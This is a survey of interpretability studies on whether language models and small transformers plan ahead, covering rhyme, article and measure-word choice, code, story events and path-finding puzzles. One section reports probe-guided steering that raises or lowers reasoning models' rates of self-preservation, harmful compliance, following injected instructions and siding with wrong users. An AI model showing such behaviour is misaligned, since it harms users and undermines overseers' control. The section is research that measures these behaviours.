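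The choice of features could explain this failure. Jacopin searched for features by the words they promote, and such features tend to act on the next token. Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's rhyme backward and found features at the newline that influenced a word much later in the line. Jacopin's open transcoders had no tools for this kind of tracing. A separate survey of every active feature found no concentration of rhyme features at the newline, but it covered only one prompt per pairing and also judged features by the words they promote. Jacopin's search and the survey could both miss a plan in a more abstract form.

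Copying the whole newline state avoids the problem because it requires no features. Jacopin paired poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme. Jacopin then replaced the newline state in one poem with the one from the other at every layer and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The model used the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The original rhyme did not become less common either.

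The two newline states differed slightly, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The newline state therefore contained some information about the preceding word, but changing it had no clear effect on the rhyme. The patch did sometimes change the start of the line, where the other poem's last word appeared 33 times with the patch and 4 times without it.

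This is good evidence against a rhyme plan at the newline in Gemma 2 2B, though the experiment lacked one useful control. Jacopin checked that the method did not produce false effects, but did not patch the cue word to show that the method could redirect this model's rhymes. In the small Gemma-3 models that Ma and Rui tested, patching worked at the last word but also failed at the newline. Jacopin could not run the patching test on Llama 3.2 1B because that model rhymed in at most 8% of lines on poems of the required form.

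### How much of the disagreement is real?

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from comparing edits at different positions. Changing the last word of the first line can redirect the rhyme in most models, and changing the token before the rhyme can do so in some small ones, but neither result requires a plan for the whole line. The studies agree far more closely on edits at the newline, where finding a plan would be more informative. Gemma-3-27B and Gemma 2 9B respond strongly to these edits, and the smaller models mostly do not.

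Model size explains only part of this. The rhyme becomes easier to read at the newline as models grow, but Llama-3.1-70B hardly responds to an edit there, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does. Gemma-3-12B is also larger than Gemma 2 9B, yet patching its newline never produced the new rhyme in 100 lines. Tokenization cannot fully explain it either. Gemma models treat the comma and the newline as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama models combine them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models split the text the same way as Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes Gemma-3-27B from the others.

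For the same reason, Jacopin's results from models of up to 2.6B parameters provide little evidence about Claude. Jacopin says the results limit where the Claude result applies but don't refute it, and treats improvisation as the simplest explanation for these small models, though not an established one.

The definition of success also varies. Maar and colleagues count any word in the new rhyme family, while the Claude experiment required a particular word, whether or not it rhymed. Jacopin's April paper presents a 70% figure for Gemma alongside the 70% reported for Claude, but the Claude figure is the share of lines that ended in the injected word. The Gemma figure is the share of tests (95 of 136) in which the injected word's probability was highest at the final token, even if that probability was tiny.

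Three disagreements remain after allowing for these differences. The most direct is about Qwen3. Maar and colleagues find that steered Qwen3 lines lead toward the new rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen find that they do not. Both teams tested the 8B and 14B models and edited the end of the first line, so model size and edit position cannot easily explain the disagreement. But the teams used different edits and different tests of adaptation. Running the regeneration test on the lines that Hanna and Ameisen edited would help show which of these is responsible.

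Researchers also disagree about whether averaged differences can steer rhymes in the smallest models. Maar and colleagues report success in every model from 1B upward. In the April paper, Jacopin applied a similar contrast to 20 rhyme groups in Gemma 2 2B and got the target less than 0.5% of the time for every group. Five other methods that did not use transcoders also failed.

The September paper partially replicates the averaged-difference method on three models. Steering reduced the share of rhyming lines from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. These results do not settle whether the rhyme experiments hold up, because the two studies used different layers and measures. Jacopin edited a fixed layer about 80% of the way through each network and reported whether the lines rhymed. Maar's team chose the most effective layer, which for the last word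 was usually an early one, and counted lines that rhymed with the new rhyme family.

The remaining dispute is over what a model represents at the newline when an edit there works. Anthropic's researchers found features for particular words in Claude, while the evidence from open models points mainly to a rhyme sound, with a hint of something more specific in Gemma-3-27B. The models may work differently, or the tools may detect different parts of the same process. None of the five papers examined Gemma-3-27B with transcoder features, so they cannot show whether it also represents a candidate word before it starts the line.

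## What happens when anticipated words and outcomes are edited outside poetry?

Researchers have also edited anticipated words in grammar tests, answers to questions and computer code, where only a single word may prepare for the anticipated one. Two studies from 2026 examine much more distant outcomes, namely how a chain of reasoning will end and what kind of event will come next in a story.

An activation that predicts what a model will do may represent an outcome that the model is working toward. Editing it should then change both the outcome and the words that prepare for it. The activation may instead be a forecast that the model computes but doesn't use, in which case editing it changes nothing. Or it may represent the current context, such as the subject of a question. Editing it can then change the answer and the words leading up to it, even if the model hasn't yet chosen the answer.

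### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen built their a/an test from 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". The model reads one completed example and then an unfinished sentence, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and has to choose the article before it writes the noun. All the Qwen3 models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but among the five models from 0.6B to 14B, only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

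In the 14B model, features for "accountant" are active on the word "is", and they activate other features that promote "an". To test such features across the whole dataset, the researchers used a program to find them. It selected features active on "is" that either promoted the expected noun or had it in five of the ten texts that activated them most. The edit adds

W₂(z′ − z)

to the MLP's output, where z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the change and W₂ is the transcoder's output matrix. The rest of the MLP's output stays as it was. If a feature has an activation of 2 and an output direction d, zeroing it subtracts 2d, while raising it fivefold adds 8d. The boost is therefore four times as large as the ablation.

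Zeroing the features in sentences a model had completed correctly made "an" less likely. Raising them fivefold in sentences it had got wrong made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. These two models had far fewer of the features active when they failed than when they succeeded, so the boost may supply something they had computed too weakly. Neither edit had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because "a" is the default and a model needs information about the noun only when it has to override that default.

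The random-feature and frozen-feature controls from section 2 support this account. The frozen-feature control rules out a purely direct effect of the noun features on the article.

Editing a mere forecast would not have changed the article. The general subject of the sentence can't fully explain the result either, since a bookkeeper also handles financial records, but the word "bookkeeper" takes "a". The experiment measured only the article, though, so it doesn't show that the same edit would have changed the noun.

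### Verbs, Spanish nouns and Chinese measure words

In the is/are task, the model reads that there were 2 cats and 1 went away, then continues from "Now, there". It must work out how many are left before choosing the verb. The 8B and 14B models always wrote "is" when one animal was left, while smaller models mostly failed. But the smaller models could do the subtraction. When given the wrong verb, they still wrote the right number, as in "there are 1 dog".

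Zeroing and boosting the features for the number had much the same effect as in the article task, but only in sentences that needed "is". The direct effect on the verb was also somewhat stronger here, so the evidence for an intermediate step is weaker.

In the Spanish task, models had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun. No model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and the edits had little effect. Few features for the expected noun were active, and the active ones responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger representation of the noun would do.

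In Chinese, a measure word goes between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether they could switch a model's measure word by editing its features for the upcoming noun. Using ten sentences, they weakened the features for one sentence's noun and strengthened the features for another's. The models then produced the second noun's measure word in 20% to 52.2% of cases, and larger models generally did so more often.

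The researchers conclude that the features also control the noun, but the direct effect alone was about half as strong as the effect of the full edit. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a feature for the noun may promote the measure word directly.

### Planned words in ordinary stories

Hanna and Ameisen also steered the models on fragments from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. When they used features from the article task, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The researchers take this as further evidence that the features don't promote articles directly. It also suggests that the features affect the article mainly in sentences that already call for one.

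In another test, the researchers used features that, in couplets, had promoted a rhyme word such as "night" or "dream" before the model wrote it. They set these features to 3, 5 or 7 times their original values. An output passed if it contained the word, remained coherent up to that point and adapted the earlier words to fit it. In one successful case, "saw a cat and started to follow it" became "saw a cat in the night".

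Even in the 14B model, only 10% of outputs passed all three tests. Steering too strongly could force the word into places where it made no sense. The successful examples tend to be short, familiar phrases such as "in the night" and "recurring dream". Nothing in the fragments required these words, so the test shows what the features can make a model write, but not that the model plans its stories this way.

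### Steering toward a different answer

Maar and colleagues tested the choice between "a" and "an" in question answering, using the same 23 models and steering method as in their rhyme study. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote 13 questions suggesting each noun without naming it. They calculated steering vectors from these questions and added them at a single token near the end of other questions.

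Steering models toward "heart" on a question about an eye made "heart" more common in their answers, and "a" more common relative to "an". The choice of article shifted as predicted across all 23 models. But the new noun still appeared much less often than it did in answers to questions written to elicit it. Maar and colleagues suggest that the models spread information about the answer over several positions and layers.

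The edit may also have changed the model's representation of the question rather than a planned answer. Questions that suggest "eye" are likely to be about seeing, and questions that suggest "heart" are likely to be about blood or the pulse. A model that had not planned a noun could start from the altered subject and choose one only when it had to write the article. The researchers also counted articles anywhere in the answer, so some may have belonged to other nouns.

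Neutral questions, which either noun could answer, partly addressed the first problem. Steering changed these answers more easily, and the articles again shifted with the noun. This is better evidence that the edit affected the answer, although the vectors still came from questions about different subjects.

A smaller experiment on Gemma-3-27B used questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The model continued from "Now there". For each of the two possible answers, 1 and 3, the researchers used 30 questions to calculate the steering vectors and 10 to test them.

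| Direction of steering | Wrote the new verb | Wrote the new number |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | 52.8% | 0% |
| From 3 to 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

Steering from 1 to 3 often changed the verb but never the number, so it may have affected only whether the model treated the subject as plural. Steering from 3 to 1 changed both, but not often. On the question about the keys, the model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. If this was one of the ten test questions, it alone would account for nearly all of the 9.4% average.

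Maar and colleagues also checked whether the new verb could have caused the new number. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". This control matters because the larger Qwen3 models in the other study tended to write "1" after a wrong "is". At least in the question about the keys, the edit seems to have changed something that affected both the verb and the number. This could be the planned answer or the model's record of how many keys were lost.

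### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in 60 short Python tasks that instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B could solve. Applying their test from section 2 to every feature at every position would take more than 40 million edits per prompt, so they started with a set of features that could recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction for the next token. They kept the features that promoted some later token and steered against them in groups of about 50. When a group passed the test, they searched for the earliest place where the edit still removed the later token.

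They classified 13 tasks as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. The same model improvised its rhyme in the carrot couplet.

In one of the planned tasks, the model had to write code to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was active in layer 17 of 26, on the indentation before the first line of code. When the researchers steered against it, the model began its program differently, never sorted the digits and failed the tests. The feature plausibly represents a plan, because it is active after the instructions and promotes a step that the program needs.

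Another task required a formula for tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The researchers traced a feature for the "2" in the formula back to layer 0, at the word "find" in the instructions. The model has done very little processing at that point, so the feature can hardly represent a formula it has already chosen. Steering the feature there probably changed how the model read the task.

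The base version of Gemma, without instruction tuning, gave a wrong formula for the same task. It had features that promoted both the correct "2" and a minus sign from the wrong formula. Steering against the minus sign led the model to write the correct formula. General damage to the model would be unlikely to correct its answer, but the edit may have worked only by making the wrong formula harder to write.

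The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning improves how a model selects among plans rather than creating its ability to plan. The difference could also be because the planned tasks were harder.

### Choosing sentences by their predicted outcome

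In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, while a model was still reasoning, how it would eventually behave. They studied four open reasoning models and six behaviors, such as complying with a harmful request or siding with a user who was in the wrong. After each sentence of reasoning, they had the model complete its response at least ten times and recorded how often the behavior occurred. They then trained probes to predict this frequency from the activations at the end of the sentence.

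The probes correctly predicted whether the behavior was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and behavior. Other probes, trained only on final answers, could detect a behavior that was already in the text but were much worse at predicting it early in the reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that the models have separate *prediction features* and *detection features*. But part of the gap may arise simply because the detection probes were never trained on activations from the reasoning.

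The researchers used the prediction probes to steer the model without editing any activations. The model wrote ten candidates for its next sentence, a probe estimated how likely each was to lead to the behavior, and the program kept the candidate with the highest or lowest estimate. The table gives the percentage of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B that showed each behavior.

| Behavior | Steered away | No steering | Steered toward |
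|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a smaller, immediate reward | 5.1 | 46.2 | 88.9 |
| Seeks wealth | 15.1 | 43.1 | 81.2 |
| Tries to preserve itself | 22.6 | 47.0 | 78.1 |
| Complies with a harmful request | 29.0 | 70.2 | 89.5 |
| Follows an instruction injected into its input | 28.2 | 61.6 | 82.1 |
| Sides with a user who is in the wrong | 13.8 | 69.7 | 93.9 |

Some effects in the other models were smaller. In Qwen3-14B, for instance, editing lowered the rate of following injected instructions from 79.3% to 72.7% or raised it to 87.7%.

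These results show that the forecasts are useful, but not that the model relies on them. In one example, a response that opened with "Okay, so I need to" had a 70% chance of ending in compliance with a harmful request, compared with 40% for "Alright, so I need to". Choosing the first opening makes compliance more likely whether or not the model uses the probed activations. An outside program that predicted the outcome equally well from the text could steer the model the same way.

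Kortukov and colleagues compared their method, sentence selection, with ordinary activation steering, which calculated a direction from final answers and added it at every generated token. In the DeepSeek model, the two methods were similarly strong when the researchers excluded settings that ruined too many responses. Activation steering made the text less predictable, a sign of lower quality, in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 1 of 12 for sentence selection. In gpt-oss-20b, activation steering was stronger for three behaviors but broke almost all the responses for the other three.

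This comparison changes both the features and the method of steering, so it can't show that prediction features are better places to edit. A direct test would be to add a prediction probe's direction to the activations at the end of one sentence and measure whether the proportion of completions that show the behavior changes.

### More social events in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, edited activations with a direction that predicts future events. They asked four models to "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model identified the main events and labeled each as changing one or more of a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. Three human readers checked 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 91.9% of the events.

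Probes at the end of each event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on each type's overall frequency. To test whether the activations contained information beyond the story so far, Jung and colleagues trained similar predictors on a separate model's numerical summaries of the text. The probes significantly outperformed both main versions of these predictors only for the next event. Their longer-range predictions may therefore reflect what the existing plot makes likely, such as a confrontation after an unresolved quarrel.

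In the steering experiment, the researchers added or subtracted the direction in OLMo-3.1-32B that predicted a social event next. They did this at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the story. They set the strength to k times the direction's normal variation at the end of the first event. Each condition had 100 stories, matched by random seed. The table shows the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points.

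| Strength | Added, compared with no steering | Subtracted, compared with no steering | Added, compared with random | Subtracted, compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 16 | +17.13 | −24.36 | +23.70 | −17.78 |
| k = 32 | +26.07 | −32.70 | +33.88 | −24.88 |

The random direction alone lowered the share of social events by 6.58 points at k = 16. Some of the decrease from subtracting the probe's direction may therefore be a general effect of disturbing the model, but that effect can't explain the increase from adding the probe's direction. The experiment used only one random direction, so it doesn't show how much this effect varies between random directions.

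At k = 16, stories also averaged 3.61 social events without steering, 4.61 when the researchers added the direction and 1.44 when they subtracted it. Adding the direction reduced the share of events involving inner states by 6.97 points and the share involving the outside world by 9.76. At k = 32, 7 of the 100 stories with the added direction had no identifiable events.

The same method failed in Gemma-4-31B, even though its probes were the most accurate overall. At k = 8, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of social events. Most of the stories broke down at that strength, and all of them did at higher strengths. Accurate probes therefore did not provide a usable steering direction, at least with this method.

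The edit clearly changed OLMo's stories, but it acted on every word. It may have made the model write about relationships throughout, as a request for a story about friendship would, without changing a plan for any particular event. Jung and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the activations at the end of one event determine the next event.

A more informative experiment would make the edit once, at the end of an event, and leave the text so far unchanged. If the activations were only a forecast, the next event should stay the same. If the next event became social, the researchers could ask the edited model to summarize the story so far. A changed summary would suggest that the edit altered the model's understanding of the context. If the summary stayed the same and the model began preparing for the new event in the sentences before it, the edit would more likely have changed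 an intended outcome.

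## Do transformers trained on path-finding puzzles search for the path?

With a path-finding puzzle, a researcher can easily calculate in advance what an edited network ought to write, which isn't possible with a story-writing model. The network is given a list of connections, a start and a goal, and has to write out the route. The researcher generates every puzzle and knows the correct route, as well as several algorithms that would find it. If the network uses one of these algorithms, a particular activation should encode a particular point on the route, and the researcher can work out what replacing that activation should do.

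Most of the networks in these experiments are small transformers trained from scratch on a single kind of puzzle. Several of them work out routes over many steps. It is harder to tell whether they search, because in some puzzles a network can work backward from the goal without ever having to choose between paths.

### Climbing the tree from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer on trees with 16 nodes, in which each node leads to at most two others. The input lists the tree's 15 edges in random order, then names the goal and the root, where the path begins. The goal is always a leaf, a node with nothing below it. The model has six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It can't have memorized the answers, because the researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labeled trees of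 this size.

The researchers found that the network climbs from the goal toward the root, a method they call *backward chaining*. Because each node has only one parent, this avoids the choice the model would face at every fork on the way down. In layer 1, the attention head copies each edge's parent to the position of its child. It also copies the goal to the last position in the text, where the model produces its next token. In each later layer, the head attends to the edge that leads to the node it has just reached and copies that edge's parent to the last position. With six layers, the network can therefore climb five edges.

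Take an invented tree with the four edges 1→2, 1→3, 3→4 and 4→5, where the root is 1 and the goal is 5.

| Layer | Edge the head finds | Node it adds at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5 (the goal) |
| 2 | 4→5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3→4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1→3 | 1 (the root) |

Node 3 is directly below the root on this path, so the model writes 3. It then repeats the climb with 3 as its current node and writes 4, and then 5. The climb is complete before layers 5 and 6, and it never uses the dead end at node 2.

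### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

On this account, the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, and nothing else about its output matters. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by causal scrubbing. In the example, they would replace the output of layer 3 with its output on a completely different tree, as long as node 3 is also two edges above the goal there. If the account is right, the model should still find the path. They measured the result as

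recovered performance = (L(scrubbed) − L(random)) / (L(model) − L(random))

where L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. L(model) is the loss of the intact network, L(scrubbed) is its loss after the swap, and L(random) is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. If these are 0.10, 0.27 and 3.50, the network has recovered 3.23/3.40, or 95%, of its performance.

For paths of up to five edges, the network recovered close to 100%. This is causal evidence that little in the heads' outputs matters besides the predicted node. However, a head with no effect on the model's output would also pass this swap test, so the claim that the heads do the climbing also relies on other evidence. Probes recovered each edge perfectly from its child's position after layer 1 (an F1 score of 1.00), but hardly at all from its parent's position (0.19). The weights of the heads in layers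 1 and 2 fit the proposed roles, and the attention patterns in later layers follow the climb. A further test would be to swap outputs between trees with *different* nodes at the same height. If the heads do the climbing, the model should then follow the false ancestor.

### When the goal is too far away

Some paths in a 16-node tree are longer than five edges. For these, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial routes at *register tokens*, positions such as commas whose content the model no longer needs. Suppose the last position holds the route B→C→G, where G is the goal, and a register token holds A→E→B. Both routes contain B, so the model can merge them into A→E→B→C→G.

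A probe could read the expected partial routes from the register tokens after layer 4, with an F1 score of 92.8%. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced the activations at those positions with activations from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five, but it clearly damaged predictions on longer paths. The model therefore depends on the register tokens when the path is too long for backward chaining from the goal to cover. The patching replaced everything at these positions, so the evidence that they hold routes in particular comes from the probe and attention patterns.

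The model does not tailor the starting points of the partial routes to the puzzle. For example, one register token usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the text. The labels are random, and the model computes these routes before it reads the goal, so some turn out to be useless.

The last two layers also contain a fallback heuristic. Their heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each of these edges lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. The two effects roughly cancel for most nodes, but a leaf elsewhere in the tree has no children, so its score only falls. If a child of the current node has children of its own, its score only rises, because the heads skip the edge that would have lowered it. The model therefore favors children that are not dead ends. This is often enough on long paths, because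 a long path in a 16-node tree leaves few nodes for side branches. This description of the heuristic comes from probes and the heads' weights.

Causal scrubbing gave results consistent with this account. On paths longer than five edges, the first four layers still behaved as backward chaining predicts, but swapping the outputs of the last two layers made the model confidently wrong. The researchers analyzed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the model had trained on shuffled lists. Their preliminary observations suggest that the model uses similar mechanisms for other orders, with different register tokens.

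The network uses a distant goal to choose its next step, so it looks ahead. But it doesn't need to generate alternative routes and choose among them, because only one route leads from the goal up to the root. It needs several layers only because it has to trace that whole route before it writes anything. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn this kind of task if it writes out the path from goal to root and then reverses it.

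### Storing everything within reach

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) used puzzles in which going backward can also involve choices. The puzzles are graphs with one-way connections and no loops, and several connections may lead to the same vertex, or point. Given a start and a goal, the model has to name the next vertex on a path between them. The researchers measured difficulty by *lookahead*, which is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. Wrong branches count because a model that has followed all of them to their ends can identify the right one by elimination.

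The model's accuracy depended heavily on its training examples. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on them did badly when the lookahead was larger. The researchers built a balanced set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help. A six-layer model trained on this set was almost always right.

They propose that this model stores, at each vertex, the set of vertices reachable from it. If the set for vertex 1 contains 3, and the set for 3 contains 5, an attention head can merge the two sets and record that 5 is reachable from 1. The model does this for all vertices at once. Because each merge can double the distance covered, five layers could in principle cover 2⁵ = 32 steps, while five layers of backward chaining cover 5. The model may also store, at each vertex, the set of vertices that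 can reach it.

To test this, Saparov's team reconstructed the computation behind individual answers:

1. They set each attention weight in the last layer to zero, and then to a large value, and marked the weights that mattered to the answer.
2. They repeated this in earlier layers, also marking weights that affected the important attention in the last layer.
3. For each marked weight, they replaced one vertex label in the input or removed the information about one position. This showed which parts of the input the head was using when it connected two positions.
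4. They linked these operations together and looked for an unbroken chain of merges that carried every vertex on the path to the final answer.

They applied the procedure to 2,000 new puzzles and found the merging algorithm in almost all examples for the trained models, but not in a network with random weights. The merges were often smaller than they could have been, probably because the model had more layers than it needed. This may explain why a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

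The evidence is partly causal. The edits show which attention connections matter and what information they depend on, but the researchers inferred the stored sets by fitting these connections to their hypothesis. They discarded operations that didn't fit and acknowledge that the model may also use other algorithms or heuristics. A direct test would replace the set stored at one vertex with a set that contains the goal and check whether the model then moves toward that vertex.

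This algorithm is closer to search than backward chaining is, because it explores many branches and uses the results to choose a move. But it explores every branch without weighing one against another, and it does so from vertices unrelated to the question.

For models with eight layers and a fixed width, the share of 14 training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger models did not clearly need less training to find the solution. Some models could also write out intermediate steps, such as a *depth-first search*, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. These models needed only three layers but still struggled on larger graphs.

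Transformers can represent a suitable algorithm despite these failures. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that performs depth-first search and looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers and 17 for seven. It also proves that training can find this solution if the examples include suitably chosen written steps.

### Changing the maze instead of the route

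A network that computes its route from an internal map should take a different route when the map changes. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two six-layer transformers, Stan and Terry. The input lists the open connections between neighboring squares, each followed by a semicolon, and then gives the start and target. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

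In both models, heads in the first layer gather the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after this layer and looked for features that indicated whether a given connection was present. Terry has one feature for each connection, while Stan combines a feature for the particular connection with a general one that is active at semicolons. An edit along a probe's direction would probably disturb both of Stan's features, which may be why earlier attempts to edit such models with probes failed.

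To add a connection, the researchers raised its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They tried about 200 mazes per connection and counted an edit as successful if the model behaved as the altered maze required. In one example, they switched on Terry's feature for an opening between two squares, and Terry produced a path through it. As a control, they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's unedited copy, and the models' behavior did not change.

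The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one route to the target. An added connection can change a correct path only by creating a second route. When the edit works, the model follows the new route even though the old one is still open, and its training included no mazes with two routes. Adding a connection worked in 35% of cases in Stan, even though that model fails when the input itself lists an extra connection.

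Removing connections worked less well than adding them, and it never worked in Stan. The failure in Stan is weak evidence about its map, because the removal tests began with mazes that contained one additional connection, and Stan could not solve those even before the edit.

These edits are causal evidence that the models use an internal map. They don't show how the models get from the map to the route, because the researchers edited connections rather than the path. A model could respond to a new opening whether it worked back from the target, merged reachable sets or compared distances. Large language models may lack a map that works in every format. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of 5 by 5 mazes written as lists of connections but only 34% of those drawn as grids. This test examined only the model's answers,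 not its internal representations.

### What a star graph rewards

The same architecture can learn different methods depending on its training. Researchers often study this with *star graphs*, in which several separate branches of equal length lead away from a central start and the goal is at the end of one. Only the first step requires a decision. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that following the only path back from the goal and reversing it is much simpler than exploring the branches.

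Transformers often fail to learn even this simple method through ordinary language-model training, in which the model predicts each node of the path given the correct earlier nodes. It can predict every node but the first by following the only edge out of the previous node, so most of the training signal rewards a trick that doesn't help with the first step.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once. The loss for k tokens averages the usual error over all of them:

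loss = average over t and m of −log p(m)(x(t+m) | x(1), …, x(t)), for m = 1 to k

Here p(m) is the probability from a separate output unit that predicts the token m places ahead. When answering, the model uses only the unit for the next token. On graphs with two branches of five nodes, models trained only on the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing between the branches. With 500,000 training examples, models that also predicted one further token reached 100%.

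The researchers explain the difference with a simplified two-layer transformer. In one example, the input lists the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the goal 0 and the start 3, and the model has to write 6 and then 0. The additional output unit reads directly from layer 1 and has to predict the token after next, which is the goal. The goal always comes immediately before the start in the input, so layer 1 learns to copy information from one position back. It does the same in the list of edges, where it copies 6 to the position of 0. Layer 2 can then find the goal in the list and read the 6 stored there.

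Training the model only on the next token instead pushes layer 1 away from attending to the previous position, because the correct answer, 6, is never in the position just before the start. Huang and colleagues proved this for a simplified model in which attention in layer 1 depends only on the distance between positions. An eight-layer transformer trained on larger star graphs had similar attention patterns. This evidence for the mechanism does not include edits to activations, but the example suggests a simple one. If an experimenter replaced the goal 0 with 2 in the last position's activations after layer 1, the model should write 7 instead of 6.

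Predicting several tokens at once does more than block the trick of following the previous node's only edge. It still helped in most settings on trees that branch at every node, where that trick is impossible. However, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a model predicting four tokens at once also failed on star graphs with five branches of length five. A model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly.

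Another way to make the puzzle easier is to let the model write the path in any order. A diffusion language model starts with all the tokens of its answer hidden and fills them in over several steps. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, found that such models fill in a star graph's path from the goal back to the start, so each step requires finding only one edge. As the graphs grew, models that wrote from left to right needed far more training examples than the diffusion models.

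The researchers tested their explanation by changing the task:

- When both kinds of model had to write the path backward, they needed similar amounts of training.
- The same was true when the models had to predict only the first step, so that the diffusion model could not fill in the later nodes before it.
- It was also true when the input already contained the first step, leaving nothing to decide.

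These experiments are good causal evidence about what makes the task hard to learn, but they do not identify which activations produce an answer, because the analysis of activations was only correlational. The left-to-right models kept information about each node's distance from the center, while the diffusion models mostly kept the node's identity. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models learned an efficient shortcut instead of learning to look ahead.

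The left-to-right models from Trainin's team eventually solved the puzzles they had trained on, which seems to contradict the 50% that Huang's team found. But Trainin's team also trained its models to predict the description of the graph, which made learning much faster, and gave them up to 50 million examples. So left-to-right models can learn the task, but how easily they learn it depends a lot on what else they have to predict.

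### How deep a path can a model learn to trace?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked how many steps a language model can learn to trace internally before it writes an answer. Their models had to name only the first node on the correct branch of a star graph, without writing any reasoning. Each model trained on branches of a single length and received no help with the intermediate steps.

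A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned the task for branches of three nodes but not four. A language model with 7 billion parameters could not learn longer branches either, though unlike the small transformer, it could handle ten branches. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five nodes after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven with examples in its prompt and its written reasoning turned off.

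The models seem to have more trouble finding the method than using it. Models trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-node branches could solve some puzzles of those lengths. Models taught to write out the path back from the goal learned to handle 20 steps within 20 training updates. After the researchers gradually removed the written steps, the small transformer traced up to six nodes internally on graphs with two branches.

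This helps explain why different training methods gave different results. Saparov's team mixed short and long lookaheads, so a model could learn to trace a few steps and then extend the same method. Xu and colleagues did not mix them, so their models had to discover the whole computation at once.

The small transformer seems to work backward. On puzzles with three or more branches, it concentrated its attention on the edges between the goal and the start if it had learned to solve them, but spread it almost evenly over the branches if it had not. The fine-tuned language models' mistakes also fit this account. On branches longer than those in its training, 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were later nodes on the correct branch, as expected if it traced back from the goal and stopped too soon. Both findings are correlational, because the researchers did not alter the attention or the nodes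 the models had supposedly reached.

### Finding the way by distance

A network can also solve a path-finding puzzle without tracing connections one at a time. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of 3 to 10 nodes, where connections run both ways and may form loops. A two-layer model solved 99.42% of puzzles on new graphs, and the researchers found no sign of backward chaining.

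They propose that the first layer places the graph's edges on a kind of map and that the second layer picks the edge closest to the target. The map resembles one from *spectral graph theory*, which represents a network of connections as a matrix and uses its eigenvectors as coordinates. To construct it, one makes a new graph with a point for every edge of the original and links two points if their edges share a node. If A is the matrix of these links and D is the diagonal matrix that counts the links at each point, the coordinates come from the eigenvectors of

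I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

with the smallest eigenvalues above zero, where I is the identity matrix. Edges that are closely connected in the graph usually get similar coordinates.

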